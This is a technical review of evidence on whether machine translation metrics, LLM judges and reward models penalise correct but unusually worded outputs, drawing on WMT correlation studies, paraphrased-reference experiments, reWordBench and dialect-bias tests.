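They looked for outliers in the human scores alone. A system that raters like but a metric scores low would also stand out on a plot of the two scores, but removing it would be a mistake because it may be evidence of a fault in the metric. If a metric penalised novelty, a good system with unusual wording would appear on the plot in this way, so routinely removing such outliers would delete the best evidence for the penalty.

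WMT's organisers had also reported in 2019 that, for 7 of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below when they kept only the four best systems. This is weak evidence that metrics fail on good translations, because Mathur and colleagues found that correlations over any four neighbouring systems vary widely, whatever the systems' quality. In German–English, BLEU's correlation with raters' scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

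Studying many more systems avoids that problem. Kocmi and colleagues, then at Microsoft, used 2.3 million human ratings to compare metrics on 3,344 pairs of systems. COMET ordered 83.4% of the pairs as the raters did, and BLEU 74.6%. A version of COMET that uses no reference translation reached 83.2%. On the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant difference in human scores, COMET agreed with the raters 96.5% of the time and BLEU 88.2%. These figures imply agreement of about 70% and 60% on the remaining pairs, where the raters' own order may be partly due to chance. The gap between the metrics was wider on the 78 pairs tested with transcripts of parliamentary debates, where COMET agreed with the raters on 93.6% and BLEU on 61.5%.

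With a large test set, a difference in metric scores can be statistically significant even if people would not notice it. In the 2025 WMT data, Lavie and colleagues estimate that a gap of 0.87 BLEU between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but that the gap has to be 3.0 BLEU for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. A system could therefore lose a point of BLEU through unusual wording alone and appear statistically significantly worse to a developer who ran no human evaluation.

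### Expert and crowd raters

Every measure of agreement treats the human ratings as correct. WMT's main method in the late 2010s was direct assessment, in which raters, many of them crowd workers, scored each translation from 0 to 100. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues instead had professional translators mark individual errors under MQM. Their ratings ranked the systems in a substantially different order. The translators also clearly preferred human translations to machine output, a preference the crowd ratings had not shown. WMT then adopted MQM as the standard for its metric evaluations.

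Crowd workers may have rated human translations lower because professional translators often depart further from the source's wording than machines do, which would itself be a novelty penalty. They may also have missed errors in fluent machine output. The change in ranking is consistent with both explanations. Either way, the problem affects metrics still in use, because COMET-22 was trained on direct assessments collected between 2017 and 2019.

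MQM suits unusual translations better in one respect, because annotators have to identify an error before they can deduct points, so an odd but correct rendering should lose nothing. However, they can still mark wording as unnatural. Every translation without errors also gets the top score of zero, so an inspired rendering ties with a merely adequate one. A metric that broke the tie would be penalised equally whichever rendering it scored higher.

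MQM also adds together two kinds of error. Errors of adequacy change the meaning, and errors of fluency make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. Shayegh and Kazemi measure the balance between them across the systems in a test as

$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

where σ²ₐ and σ²_f are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. Suppose the two scores are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. Then β is 0.9. A metric that measured adequacy perfectly and ignored fluency would have a correlation of 3/√10, or 0.95, with the total. One that did the opposite would reach 0.32. If the systems differed mainly in fluency, the two metrics would swap places.

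Shayegh and Kazemi show that β differs substantially between WMT datasets. To correct for this, they weight the systems to reach a chosen β, keeping the weights as even as possible. In a test where fluency hardly varies, whether a metric treats strange phrasing fairly has little effect on its rank.

### Telling good translations apart

A metric can agree with raters by giving low scores to translations of hard sentences, which usually come out badly. This does little to help a developer choose between translations of the same sentence. To separate the two abilities, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, calculated rank correlations with MQM scores on WMT's 2023 English–German data. They did this over all translations together, then within each source sentence, and then within each source sentence for only the translations that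 had no major error.

| Metric | All translations together | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 as judge) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Much of the neural metrics' advantage over BLEU disappears when the translations being compared share a source sentence. When those translations are all good, every metric does poorly, though the GPT-4 judge does best. Agrawal and colleagues also found that this judge often reported no errors in GPT-4's own translations when human annotators had marked some.

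The fall in the last column could occur even if metrics judged good translations as accurately as bad ones, because correlation drops when the translations tested differ less in quality. Suppose a metric's score is true quality plus random noise of equal variance. Its correlation with quality is then 0.71. With the same noise, the correlation is 0.45 if the variance in quality is a quarter as large, and 0.24 if it is a sixteenth as large. These figures are close to those for xCOMET-XL. Good translations also often tie under MQM, which further limits any correlation.

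The low correlations show that differences in score between good translations mostly reflect something other than the quality annotators recorded. This could be random noise or a consistent preference for certain wording, and a correlation does not distinguish between the two.

The problem has grown as systems have improved. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes WMT's 2024 test set as nearly solved for languages with plenty of training data. It adds that errors on this set are now rare, and that differences in xCOMET scores are due more to the metric's preferences among words than to errors. The human evaluation behind this remark counted errors, so it is better evidence that errors are rare than that word preferences explain the scores. But if nearly all the translations are correct, something other than errors must explain most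 of the differences in score.

### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

WMT's two most recent evaluations included LLM judges alongside the older metrics. The 2025 figures below come from Lavie and colleagues and are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The 2026 figures come from the organisers' findings, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*, and cover eight priority pairs. The two segment-level columns use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a column.

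| Evaluator | 2025 system level | 2025 segment level | 2026 system level | 2026 segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
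| Dummy that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |

The 2025 results surprised the organisers. LLM judges were best at ranking systems, but chrF and two metrics based on vector similarity scored highest on single segments, ahead of every metric trained on ratings. The organisers suggest possible causes, including harder source texts, longer segments and a wider variety of languages, but have no firm explanation. The dummy in the last row, which is given neither the source nor the reference and so can judge a translation only by how it reads, came within 0.065 of the best segment-level score and slightly ahead of GPT-4.1.

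chrF's success shows that distance from a reference was a useful guide to quality for the translations in this test, but that depended on how good the reference was. For English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, human raters ranked the reference only around the middle of the systems. On these pairs, chrF's system-level agreement was 0.152 lower than on pairs whose references came first, and BLEU's was 0.151 lower. Several LLM judges working without references did better on those pairs, in one case by 0.2.

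Some competing systems had also used metrics in training, which can distort the metrics' rankings, as can reranking outputs by metric score. The organisers repeated the analysis with only general-purpose language models and public translation services, which were unlikely to have done this. COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. The dummy metric that uses only the translation gained most, rising from 0.572 to 0.684. One possible reason is that training on metric scores makes translations read better than their accuracy warrants.

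Metrics can be too lenient with strange output as well as too harsh. Some systems asked to translate into Serbian Cyrillic used Latin letters instead, and human annotators scored this output below 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator detected these failures, using F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flagged outputs that were real failures. A second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%.

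In 2026 LLM judges led at both levels without using references. They had been weak on single segments a year earlier. The newer models are no doubt better, but part of the improvement may come from a change in the segment measure. The 2025 measure counted only order and ties, which may have hurt judges that often gave two translations the same round number. The new measure, pairwise difference Pearson, correlates differences between scores, so the size of a gap counts as well as its direction.

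WMT (2026) also obtained its references differently. Earlier translators had mostly worked from scratch, but these references were either machine translations edited by people or translations generated and selected automatically. An edited machine translation probably keeps much of the machine's wording. If so, a metric that relies on references would favour output that resembles other machine translations and penalise a fresh human translation. Nobody appears to have measured this effect yet, and the leading judges would avoid it because they used no references.

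The annotators also worked differently, with three translations of the same text on screen at once. Garland and Berger note that this was the first WMT evaluation to use the method and that its effect on the scores was unknown when they entered. Seeing alternatives might help an annotator recognise that an unexpected wording is valid, but it might also make that wording look wrong because it differs from the others.

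*Hy-MT3* compares a rubric-based LLM judge with individual annotators. The judge and ten annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the averages of the revised scores served as the correct answers. The judge ordered 59.9% of the pairs correctly, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. The report also stresses the judge's stability. Its scores for the same translation varied by 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 points between the ten annotators. But this compares repeated runs of one judge with scores from ten different people, and a judge that consistently penalised unusual translations would also have stable scores.

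### Text from an unfamiliar field

The WMT ratings used to train metrics mostly cover news, social media and similar text. Tests of these metrics on other kinds of text are the closest this record comes to testing the third sense of "unusual", distance from an evaluator's training data.

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports expert MQM annotations of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. On these translations, metrics trained on human ratings lost much of their agreement with human raters, relative to string-based metrics and pretrained metrics not trained on ratings. But the translation systems and the annotators differed from those in the WMT data, so either difference could have caused the drop.

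In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had the same six systems translate three kinds of English text into German, Korean and Chinese: WMT news, public documents on medicines, and shift workers' log entries from pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The log entries are terse and full of abbreviations. Because they are a company's private records, an LLM judge should not have seen them in training, although the researchers had fine-tuned one of the six translation systems on such entries. For each language, the same annotators rated all three kinds of text, and at least two annotators rated each translation.

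The metrics seemed to work well on single segments. For Chinese, agreement with a human annotator was 0.60 on news and 0.62 on log entries for the metrics fine-tuned on ratings. For ReMedy, the metric trained on preferences, it was 0.62 on news and 0.69 on log entries. These figures were close to the agreement between two annotators.

But the annotators' inconsistency had hidden the metrics' faults. When Schmidt and colleagues ranked whole systems, which averaged out random errors, annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on the log entries, at 0.96 or more, while the metrics reached only 0.78 to 0.87. On news, the metrics had scored about 0.85 to 0.91, close to the human figure.

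Averaging on a smaller scale gave a similar result. The English–German news and medicine texts each had four annotators. Human agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.66 on news and from 0.53 to 0.63 on medicine when the average of two annotators was compared with the average of the other two, rather than one annotator with another. Replacing one annotator's scores with the average of all four raised the metrics' agreement with the human scores by 0.06 on news but only 0.03 on medicine. A metric's agreement with raters is therefore best compared with the agreement among raters on the same text, because an accuracy of 0.6 may be close to the highest the ratings allow or far below it.

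Schmidt and colleagues also averaged the scores of four metrics, but this did not improve agreement with the annotators. Averaging would have partly cancelled out independent random errors, so the metrics must have made many of the same mistakes. At least for these texts, that rules out independent random error, the most harmless explanation of the low correlations among good translations.

Schmidt and colleagues found that the fine-tuned metrics shared an error on the log entries, scoring them too low. Human annotators already gave these entries lower scores than the other texts, averaging 65 out of 100 compared with 84 for news. On a common scale, the metrics rated the entries a further 0.37 standard deviations lower than the annotators did. xCOMET also marked far too much of the text in these entries as wrong. It marked 80% of the text that annotators had marked as errors, but only 23%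 of all the text it marked matched their annotations.

Of the correlation evidence, this result comes closest to showing that learned metrics penalise novelty. Shrinkage towards the average, one of the causes discussed earlier, would make a metric too generous to the worst-rated kind of text, but the fine-tuned metrics were too harsh. Their harshness is consistent with a network that has learned to associate clipped, ungrammatical phrasing with bad translation, and so marks down faithful translations of clipped, ungrammatical notes. The fine-tuned metrics' scores also followed those of a dummy metric that reads only the translation.

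This evidence has limits. All six systems translated the same unusual source texts, so an equal penalty on every system would not change their ranking. The penalty also depended on the evaluator. ReMedy scored the log entries too high, and a GPT-4o judge showed no consistent error in either direction. The log entries are confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on them.

### Why unusual outputs barely affect the result

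Good translations with unusual wording are presumably a small minority in any test set, because systems trained on similar data tend to produce similar sentences. WMT's 2025 evaluation did have people rate only the half of the inputs whose translations varied most across systems. But translations also vary most when some systems have failed, so this selects for errors as well as originality.

A metric can penalise unusual outputs heavily with little effect on its correlation with quality if those outputs are rare. For example, if a metric's score is true quality plus random noise, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, its correlation with quality is 0.707. If the metric also takes 20 points off every unusual output, a very severe penalty, and 1% of outputs are unusual but of average quality, the correlation falls to 0.700.

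Penalising unusual translations can improve a metric's result. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of translations, and 20 of them pair an unusual translation with a usual one. The unusual translation is worse in 14 of those 20 pairs and better in 6. Metric A has no penalty and orders 60% of both kinds of pair correctly. Metric B is identical except that it always ranks the unusual translation lower, so it orders 602 pairs correctly, compared with 600 for Metric A.

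| | Ordinary pairs right (of 980) | Unusual one worse: right (of 14) | Unusual one better: right (of 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 588 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 60.0% |
| Metric B | 588 | 14 | 0 | 60.2% |

Metric B agrees with raters more often, although it is wrong about every good unusual translation. If odd phrasing is more often a mistake than an improvement, choosing metrics by their agreement with raters will tend to favour those that penalise it. Penalising odd phrasing may be sensible when ranking ordinary systems, but it is a bad way to judge a gifted translator.

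A metric that agrees well with human raters on a general test can disagree sharply with them on unusual cases. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* compared several ways of translating memes in Russian subtitles into English. A human evaluator ranked translations made using an analysis of the meme above those made without one. Three quality estimation metrics, among the strongest in recent WMT tests, tended to reverse this order, giving higher scores to translations closer to the source. The study is narrow because only the meme passages had human scores, but a literal translation is most likely to miss the joke in those passages.

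Unusual outputs are easier to detect if they all come from one system. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and each system is in 19 of them, so a metric that puts the raters' top system last loses 10 points of pairwise accuracy. The overall figure does not show which system was affected or why, so someone has to look at the individual scores, as the critics of BLEU did in 2006.

Collecting some human ratings for every system can limit the damage. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks metrics by how useful they are when combined with human ratings in this way. In the basic method, the estimate of a system's quality is the metric's average score on all its outputs, plus the average difference (human score minus metric score) on a small rated sample. If a metric takes five points off every output, the first part falls by five and the second rises by five, so the estimate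 stays the same. The correction works only for a penalty that the raters don't share, and it corrects the system's average but not the scores of individual outputs.

WMT's 2026 evaluation also produced data for a more direct test. One of its new tasks was to identify translations without errors. Among the translations that annotators found error-free, a metric that penalises novelty would wrongly flag those with unusual wording more often. The official result for this task is a single correlation coefficient over all segments, so testing for the penalty would require splitting the error-free translations by how unusual their wording is.

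## Rewording experiments: the same meaning in different words

In correlation studies, wording and quality vary together, so either could cause a low score. A rewording experiment changes a text's wording while keeping its meaning, then compares the scores. If experimenters reword a single output, they can see whether its score rises or falls. Several of the best-known experiments instead reworded the reference or every output in a comparison, which tests something different.

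### Paraphrased references

Freitag and colleagues wanted references without translationese, so they asked linguists to paraphrase the German references from WMT's 2019 English–German test. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes and metric scores hardly moved. The researchers then asked them to change each sentence as much as possible. The linguists were to read the sentence several times, note its key concepts, write a new version without looking at the original, and then change any phrases that were still too similar. The researchers also suggested using synonyms, a different starting point and a different sentence structure.

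The paraphrases greatly reduced BLEU scores. The same output from one translation system scored 39.4 against the ordinary references and 12.5 against the paraphrases. Rewording the translation affects BLEU about as much as rewording the reference, so a translation reworded this heavily would probably lose about two thirds of its score against an ordinary reference.

Despite the low scores, the paraphrases ranked systems better. The table gives Kendall's τ between each metric's ranking of systems and the human ranking.

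| Metric | 2019, ordinary references | 2019, paraphrases | 2018, ordinary references | 2018, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| chrF | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The 22 systems in 2019 form 231 pairs, so BLEU's gain of 0.07 means it ordered about eight more pairs correctly. Some of that gain may come from replacing a poor set of references, regardless of the new set's style. BLEU already reached 0.76 with a second set of ordinary translations, commissioned from ten other linguists, and paraphrasing that set raised the figure only to 0.77. The 2018 result is better evidence for the effect of style, because the gain was much larger.

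The clearest sign of a penalty comes from three translation systems that Freitag and colleagues built. One was trained only on human translations. The other two also used ordinary German text, one through back-translation and the other through automatic post-editing, in which a second model rewrites the output to sound more natural.

| | Human translations only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
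|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating of accuracy | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, ordinary references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrases | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With ordinary references, the post-edited output scored 4.8 BLEU points below the simplest system's output, although human raters considered it more accurate. A developer who relied on BLEU would have abandoned post-editing. With paraphrased references, BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the human raters, but the gaps were only 0.2 points and could easily be due to chance. The disappearance of the 4.8-point deficit is a firmer result.

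The word sequences that matched the references suggest why. For the system that human raters ranked first in 2019, the most frequent four-token match with the ordinary references was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. A translation gets credit for that phrase by keeping the English sentence structure. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Natural and literal translations both have to include those, so they lost a similar number of points for the rest of their wording.

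The paraphrases helped only when they replaced the ordinary references. When BLEU used two ordinary and two paraphrased reference sets together, τ was 0.75, the same as with the two ordinary sets alone. BLEU gives credit for a match with any reference, and the few word sequences that matched a paraphrase mostly matched an ordinary reference too, so the literal translations kept their advantage.

### Learned metrics

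BLEU can't recognise synonyms, so it predictably penalises rewording. Neural metrics might avoid this penalty because they can represent meaning. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) examines how far one such metric, Prism, favours the reference's wording.

Prism is a translation model trained on 39 languages but not on human quality ratings. It scores an English output by measuring how probable that output is as a translation of the English reference into English. The score is the average log-probability per token, so values closer to zero are better. The table shows Thompson and Post's example, with the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The last column comes from LASER, a model that represents each sentence as a vector.

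| Output | Correct? | Prism | Sentence BLEU | LASER similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | yes | −0.13 | 100.0 | 1.000 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | yes | −0.57 | 41.1 | 0.918 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | no | −0.99 | 70.8 | 0.960 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | no | −1.06 | 78.3 | 0.957 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | ungrammatical | −1.43 | 35.5 | 0.989 |

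Prism scores the correct rewording lower than the copy but higher than any of the faulty sentences. BLEU ranks the rewording below both mistranslations, and LASER ranks it last. In this example, rewording lowers Prism's score by 0.44, and naming the wrong city lowers it by 0.93. A correct sentence reworded in several places could therefore score below a near-copy with a factual error.

Thompson and Post call Prism "lexically/syntactically unbiased", by which they mean that it gives its highest probability to an exact copy of its input. An ordinary paraphrasing model learns to avoid copying, but they assume that no other sentence conveys the reference's meaning as precisely. The metric therefore penalises distance from the reference by design. The assumption is reasonable for a paraphrase of the reference but less so for a translation, which has to match the source and can be as faithful to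 it as the reference is, or more so.

To test for this bias, Thompson and Post took the English outputs of every system in WMT's 2019 evaluation, grouped them by sentence BLEU, and calculated each group's average Prism score. The average rose steadily with BLEU. For a comparison model trained on artificial paraphrases, it levelled off once BLEU passed 60, so near-copies had no advantage over looser matches. But outputs closer to the reference also tend to be better translations, so the rise in Prism's average doesn't measure a novelty penalty. The two models agreed with human raters about equally well for most language pairs. One reason is that only about 8.5% of the outputs had a BLEU above 60, where the models differed most.

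At least one later learned metric, MetricX-24, seems to depend less on wording. In one of their tests with damaged references, Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a translation of the same sentence into another language, such as Korean instead of German. This works as an extreme paraphrase, because it keeps the meaning and changes nearly every word. The chrF score fell by 40 points, twice as much as with heavy typing errors. The MetricX-24 score fell by only 0.8 points, about a tenth of the effect of typing errors. Kim and colleagues count this as a fault, since a metric should detect a reference in the wrong language. But it also suggests that MetricX-24 can match an output to a reference that shares almost none of its words, unless it ignored the foreign reference.

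*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on more ordinary rewording in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu, whose flexible word order often allows several natural arrangements of a sentence. The changes included paraphrases, synonyms and reordered sentences, which should leave a score almost unchanged, and negations and antonyms, which should lower it. The metrics responded differently to these changes, so a result for one learned metric may not hold for another. The paper also found that translation metrics agreed more closely with human ratings of fluency than with ratings of accuracy. This is a reason to test both kinds of change, because a metric that is insensitive to rewording may also be insensitive to a change in meaning.

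### A test with spelling

The simplest rewording changes only the spelling. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) made two versions of each of 20 English translations of Czech news, one with British spelling and one with American. Three quality estimation systems scored both versions.

| System | American version higher | Equal | British version higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 9 | 2 | 9 |
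| mr7.2.1 (a prompted Gemma 3 model) | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Polycand-2 (based on COMET) | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The spelling usually changed CometKiwi's score, but in no consistent direction. The prompted model gave most pairs equal scores, as it should, and the 7 to 2 split in the rest could easily be chance. Only Polycand-2 clearly favoured one spelling, scoring the American version higher in 16 pairs and lower in 4. If spelling had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But Polycand-2 also takes two other systems' translations of the same source as input, so it may have favoured American spelling because those translations used it.

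Knowles and colleagues consider the test too small for broad conclusions. They also labelled the target language as British English, American English or just English, but the label didn't affect which version scored higher. British spelling is hardly unusual, but the design is well suited to testing for a novelty penalty. Each pair differs in one known respect, a person can confirm that the meaning is the same, and the counts distinguish a consistent preference for one version from inconsistent scoring.

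### Reward models

Reward models score answers without a reference, but they could still be sensitive to wording because of the language models they are built on or the preferences they are trained on. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a chosen answer and a worse, rejected one. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations that should leave the order of the two answers unchanged, then measured accuracy again.

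Only a few of the 28 transformations are rewordings in the usual sense. One uses a Llama 3 model to paraphrase the prompt and both answers, and another translates them into Spanish and back five times. Others add typos, put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, or encode the prompt in a simple cipher. For Python code, one shortens the variable names, and another adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

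Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-scoring public reward models, including three that work as LLM judges. Accuracy fell for all of them, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier that was most accurate on the original benchmark no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solutions always give the final answer in a box, and the incorrect ones always give it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in some cases. The boxed format apparently raised a solution's score whether or not the solution was correct.

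The researchers also trained a standard reward model on HelpSteer2, the successor to the HelpSteer ratings. Its accuracy on open-ended chat fell from 93.6% to 78.3% across the transformations. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. That figure is more relevant here because the larger drop also includes the effects of typing errors, ciphers and other changes that are not original writing.

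The effect of wording may be smaller than even the 5.0 points. The researchers told Llama to keep the meaning and style exactly the same, but they checked only a small sample by hand. If a paraphrase dropped a detail from the chosen answer, the reward model may have been right to change its ranking. The paraphrases also may not be unusual in any of the three senses. Llama was rewording text that mostly came from other language models, so some paraphrases are probably more predictable than the originals.

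### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They had Llama paraphrase every answer *y* in the training data to give a second version, *ỹ*, and then trained the model to minimise the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where *s* is the human rating. (This α is a setting chosen by the developer and has no connection with the typicality bias α.) The first term is the usual error against the human rating. The second penalises any gap between the scores of the two versions, and the researchers gave it ten times the weight of the first. They compared this with a simpler method that treats each paraphrase as an extra training example with the same human rating.

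Suppose an answer has a human rating of 4. Model A gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 3, while model B gives both a 3.6.

| Training method | Loss for model A | Loss for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 1 | 0.32 |
| Penalty on the gap, α = 10 | 10 | 0.16 |

Standard training doesn't include the paraphrase, so it favours model A. Penalising the gap between the scores for the original and the paraphrase strongly favours model B, although B is less accurate on the original. A model can also reduce the gap by moving all its scores closer together, which makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

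The accuracy figures show both the benefit and the drawback. The table's harder chat questions are pairs with subtle differences, and the safety questions test whether a reward model favours refusing when that is appropriate.

| Questions | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | Gap penalty: original | Gap penalty: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
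| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the accuracy drop on chat questions from 15.3 points to 7.9, but 3.1 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original questions. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both versions, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Using the paraphrases as extra examples lowered accuracy on the original chat questions by only 0.6 points and raised it on the transformed ones from 78.3% to 80.8%.

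Training on paraphrases also helped with changes the model had never seen, such as quotation marks and typing errors. Surprisingly, it didn't always help much with paraphrases themselves. It reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on the harder chat questions.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers. A Llama 3 judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The same Llama model had written the training paraphrases, so human raters would have been a better test.

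### When both answers change

reWordBench changes the chosen and rejected answers in the same way, so a drop in accuracy does not show that reward models mark down reworded text. The design is reasonable because some transformations, such as adding stray quotation marks, make an answer worse, and lowering both scores equally is then not an error. But it also cancels out any novelty penalty that applies equally to both answers. If the chosen answer originally scores 3.0 and the rejected one 2.5, a penalty of 1.0 on each leaves their ranking, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

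| Effect of rewording | Chosen | Rejected | Still ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose 2 points | 1.0 | 0.5 | yes |
| Both gain 2 points | 5.0 | 4.5 | yes |
| Chosen loses 0.4, rejected gains 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | no |

The first row shows a severe penalty and the second a large bonus, but neither affects accuracy. In the third row, accuracy changes even though the average change in score is zero. The drop in accuracy on reWordBench therefore measures inconsistency. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the raw scores greatly but hardly affected accuracy. A shared penalty would produce this pattern, but so would a shared bonus.

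### African American Language

To find out which wording an evaluator scores higher, researchers can have it score the same answer in two versions and subtract one score from the other. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 reward models, using versions in mainstream American English and African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

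They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 prompts with two answers each, and converted the text to AAL with two sets of ten rules. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is" where AAL allows it. The other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had judged each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. In an earlier check of the spelling rules on social media posts, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the converted posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

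Mire and colleagues' first test, like reWordBench, reworded the prompts and both answers, in this case by converting them to AAL. Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by 4 points on average and at most 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When one prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but the answer "1234" higher in AAL. These results could again reflect inconsistency alone.

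They then compared each answer's scores in the two varieties. All 17 reward models gave the mainstream version a higher average score. The penalty on the converted text was fairly large, averaging 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) and ranging from 0.44 to 1.03 across the models.

The penalty might be for AAL itself or for text that rule-based conversion has made slightly unnatural. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream versions. On these, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine favoured the AAL version significantly, and two showed no significant difference. The mean effect was −0.07, slightly in favour of AAL.

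The contrast may depend partly on which version is the original. The rules turned mainstream text into AAL, whereas in the human-written pairs people mostly turned AAL into mainstream English. If conversion in either direction lowers a text's score, the rule-based pairs overstate the penalty on AAL and the human-written pairs understate it. If the human conversions lowered scores by somewhere between zero and as much as the rules did, the average penalty on AAL itself would be between −0.07 and 0.31, well below 0.68. This range is rough because the two datasets contain different kinds of text, and because the human-written pairs have no prompts, so the reward models scored them as answers to an empty message.

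A third comparison tested whether reward models favour answers in the user's own variety. With mainstream prompts, the mainstream version of the answer had an average advantage of 0.62. With AAL prompts, it still had an advantage of 0.57, whereas models that favoured the user's variety would have scored the AAL version higher. Some AAL speakers may want a mainstream answer, so this result is not necessarily an error, but training on these scores would steer a chatbot away from AAL even when the user writes in it.

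Mire and colleagues suggest that AAL is rare in the preference data used to train reward models, which would make it unusual relative to that data. Annotators' prejudice could also contribute, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### Rewording only the correct answer

Another way to find a direction is to reword the correct answer and leave the incorrect one unchanged. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, including the top-ranked model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

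In one experiment on school mathematics questions, the researchers paired an incorrect solution with a correct one of about 170 words, and then with a version of the correct one that a language model had expanded to about 480 words. The oldest reward model, built on a network called DeBERTa, favoured the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer models favoured it less often when it was long. Developers had trained the newer models not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this training overcorrected and created the opposite bias. A correction for a novelty penalty could overshoot in the same way.

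In another experiment, Fein and colleagues began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They accept that a confident correct answer should score higher than a hesitant one, but a hesitant correct answer should still score above a confident wrong one. Neither experiment used wording that was original or especially rare. The same method would work for a correct proof by an unfamiliar route or a good answer in an odd style.

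### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference that depends on whose writing an answer resembles. They took 4,800 answers from 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was under ten others, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let *s*ₘ be the average log-probability per byte under model *m*. The measure of style is

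$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x)$$

If an answer averages −0.5 under a Qwen model and has a median of −0.7 under the other nine models, Δ*s* for Qwen is 0.2, so the answer resembles that model's writing more than the others'.

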